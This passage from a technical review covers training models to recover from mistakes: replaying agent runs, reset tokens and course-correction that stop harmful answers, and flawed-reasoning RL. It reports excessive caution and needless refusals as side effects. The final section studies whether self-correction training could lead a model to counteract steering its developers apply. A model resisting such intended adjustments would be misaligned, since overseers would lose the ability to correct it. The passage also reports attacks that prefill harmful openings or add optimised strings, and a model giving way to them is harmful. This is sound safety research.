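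Leaving the rest of the original run untouched is safe when the bad call fails without changing anything. If a flight booking fails because of a misspelled field, the agent can send it again. But if the agent books the wrong flight, it has to cancel that booking before making the right one, and the original run contains no cancellation. The builder has to let an agent continue from the wrong booking and see whether it can correct the mistake.

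*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) restarts failed runs instead of having the agent undo its actions. After a failure, the agent picks an earlier decision to revise and writes a short lesson. The software resets the environment, replays the actions before that decision, and lets the agent try another branch while it can see the lesson. In an example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the software replays two moves and the agent changes the third. The model then trains to act well without seeing the lesson, so it learns to avoid the mistake, much as it would from a replacement record. In Sokoban, avoiding mistakes may be all it can learn, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

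Tree search and replay both need an environment that can return to the same state on demand. A simulator can do this, but a live shop's stock changes and an agent can't unsend an email. Replay also takes time. If the software has to restart for each continuation, sampling 16 continuations after each of 20 actions means repeating 16 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 3,360 earlier actions. For actions that can't be reversed, a replacement record seems better, though a repair record could still teach the agent to stop and tell the user what it has done.

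### Turning back from a harmful answer

Text is easier to take back than an action, as long as nobody has read it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when they had begun a harmful answer. The model then writes a new answer with the harmful text still in its context, but the software deletes everything up to the token before showing the answer to the user.

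The harmful openings came from an existing safety dataset that pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to each request. The researchers cut each unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the opening unsafe. They then added a reset and the whole safe answer after that opening. During SFT, they masked the loss on the harmful opening. DPO then used two kinds of pair. In the first, the preferred answer has a harmful opening, a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected answer is the complete harmful one. In the second, the preferred answer is safe and uninterrupted, and the rejected answer resets partway and turns harmful, which discourages needless resets.

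Only 1,367 of the roughly 13,600 pairs were about safety. An earlier mixture with equal shares of safety and general data made the models much less helpful and barely safer. The table compares each final model with one trained on the same data without resets. The violation rate is the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests, and MT-Bench measures general helpfulness on a 10-point scale.

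| Model | Violations, without → with resets | MT-Bench, without → with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% → 1.5% | 6.68 → 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% → 6.1% | 5.20 → 4.96 |

After SFT alone, Llama reset on only 0.2% of the harmful requests; after DPO, it reset on 49.9%. The comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of these requests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets interrupt safe text. On these requests, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by 12%. The models almost never reset in general tests, but the main results don't cover harmless requests that sound harmful, where needless resets seem most likely.

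Zhang and colleagues also made the reset token almost impossible to produce. Llama's violations doubled to about 3%, still well below the 5.2% baseline. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from safer first answers, and the rest from resetting. Mathematics shows a similar pattern, but resets made a bigger difference under attack. When an attacker wrote the start of the model's answer, the attack worked on Llama 2.6% of the time with resets and 85% without. An attack designed to suppress the reset token still worked 21% of the time, compared with 73% without resets.

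Discarding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) has the model return to any earlier point and replace only the harmful part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then go back a stated distance, so it doesn't have to copy out the bad passage.

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) leave the harmful opening visible and train the model to refuse to continue it. They took 50,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and cut every answer at punctuation marks about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through. They added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" after each cut and had Llama2-Chat 7B write the rest. People judged 98% of 200 sampled continuations successful.

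They then ranked six answers to each request. A fully safe answer comes first, then the four corrected answers from earliest correction to latest, then the uncorrected one. This gives 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in all, for training with DPO.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues gave models the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer and counted how often they steered away from it within 32 tokens. Llama2-Chat 7B improved from 62% to 83%, but Qwen2 7B, which started at 85%, only reached 87%. Attacks that add an optimised string to the request became less successful against both models (71% to 39% for Llama, 67% to 46% for Qwen). Attacks that use long, natural-looking prompts worked almost as often as before.

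General ability changed little. On GSM8K, for instance, Llama's score fell from 23.0% to 21.8% and Qwen's from 74.1% to 73.5%. But every request in the training data is harmful, so no pair teaches the model to continue an answer that is fine. The reported tests also don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering have a related weakness. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning into that of a 14-billion-parameter model, whose share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 68% to 48%.

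RECAP uses flawed openings during RL. For harmful requests, the opening comes from a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training. For harmless requests that sound harmful, it comes from the same model after fine-tuning that made it refuse too much. The model being trained takes over after 500 words, regardless of where an error occurs, and writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer. It is rewarded only for the answer and trains only on the text after the opening. Half of the safety requests get a flawed opening, but none of the 3,000 mathematics problems among the 5,000 training prompts do.

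The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, averaged over three runs. Ordinary RL used the same prompts.

| Measure | Before | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after an unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
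| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

On plain harmful requests, ordinary RL did nearly all the work. The flawed openings mattered most when someone tampered with the reasoning or disguised the request. They also undid the extra caution that ordinary RL had caused in this model. (A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had no such problem on this test, and both methods left it at 96.8.)

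In experiments that put flawed openings only on harmful requests, putting them on all of those requests worked less well than putting them on half, apparently because the model never practised starting safely by itself. Openings of 700 words worked less well than openings of 500. Openings with safe reasoning were worse than no openings at all, since the model could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

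These openings are planted errors, which transferred poorly in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, but here they helped even on requests with no inserted opening. Openings from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked about as well for training a Qwen model as openings from another Qwen model. Perhaps harmful reasoning is easy to recognise whatever its source, whereas a model can't tell its own wrong sums from correct ones. RL may also have contributed. Peng and colleagues leave open which flawed reasoning would be useful in mathematics.

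### Deciding what counts as wrong without an answer key

Labelling steps by sampling continuations doesn't work for safety, because a model can refuse after any opening, however harmful. Safe continuations therefore show that the model can recover, but not whether the opening was harmful.

So someone or something has to judge the text itself, and each project does this differently. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to choose the harmful openings and to score the trained models. If the classifier misses some kinds of harmful text, the training data will lack them and the test won't count them, so the measured violation rate will be too low. Xu and colleagues relied on an existing dataset's labels and cut the text by length, so an early cut may come before anything harmful. Peng and colleagues assume that an unsafe model's reasoning is flawed. But in their own tests, the 7-billion-parameter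 model answered 36% of harmful requests safely, so some of its openings were probably sound unless they filtered them.

Even a careful judge has to decide what counts as the error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model resets after writing only "Sure". The word is harmless, but it agrees to a request for a call to violence. Whether it is the first wrong step depends on whether the builder wants to catch harmful content or the decision to provide it. *SAFER* (2025) makes the judgement explicit by having the model first reason about whether the request is safe. Some of the preferred examples begin with a wrong verdict and then correct it. This makes the error easier to locate, but someone still has to supply the right verdict, which can change with the developer's policy.

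In many environments, agents at least receive a final reward, but it gives little information about which action was at fault. Agent-R has the model that made the mistake identify the faulty action. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that such self-criticism is limited when a tool returns a wrong result in the right format, because nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan and the model tends to restate it. In its tests, two methods that rely on written self-criticism did worse than the unaided model on the longest tasks. An agent that receives a plausible but wrong price has made no visible error, so training it on a record in which it apologises at that point would teach it to guess. It would be better to branch to the correction at a later action, where the agent could have checked the price.

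A builder can reduce these problems by using one judge to make the data and a different one to test the model. Having people independently label a sample of cuts, including openings of good answers to harmless requests, also helps. If the labelers often disagree about where the error is, the model can't learn a consistent place to turn back.

### Could trained self-correction resist intended changes?

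Developers sometimes adjust a model while it is running with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations at every token, for example to make it more truthful. A model trained to correct its own errors might also counteract an adjustment that its developers wanted.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began explaining probability with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. Overall, this model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

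Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Like fine-tuning the 8B model on correction records, this increased restarts but not the success rate.

The model doesn't seem to need to detect the steering to correct itself, since reading its own off-topic text was enough to prompt a correction. When the researchers switched the steering off and gave the model that text to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones, so the steering made a good correction harder.

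Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after the model corrected itself and restarted. The researchers don't yet know whether the wording of the correction or something inside the model explains the difference.

All the steering pushed the model away from the question, so every successful restart was an improvement. The researchers did not steer towards honesty, caution or any other change a developer might want, and they list that as an open question. They argue that a model can't tell helpful steering from harmful steering, but they did not test this. A developer who relies on steering could check by applying the same steering before and after training on repair records and counting how often the model abandons it.
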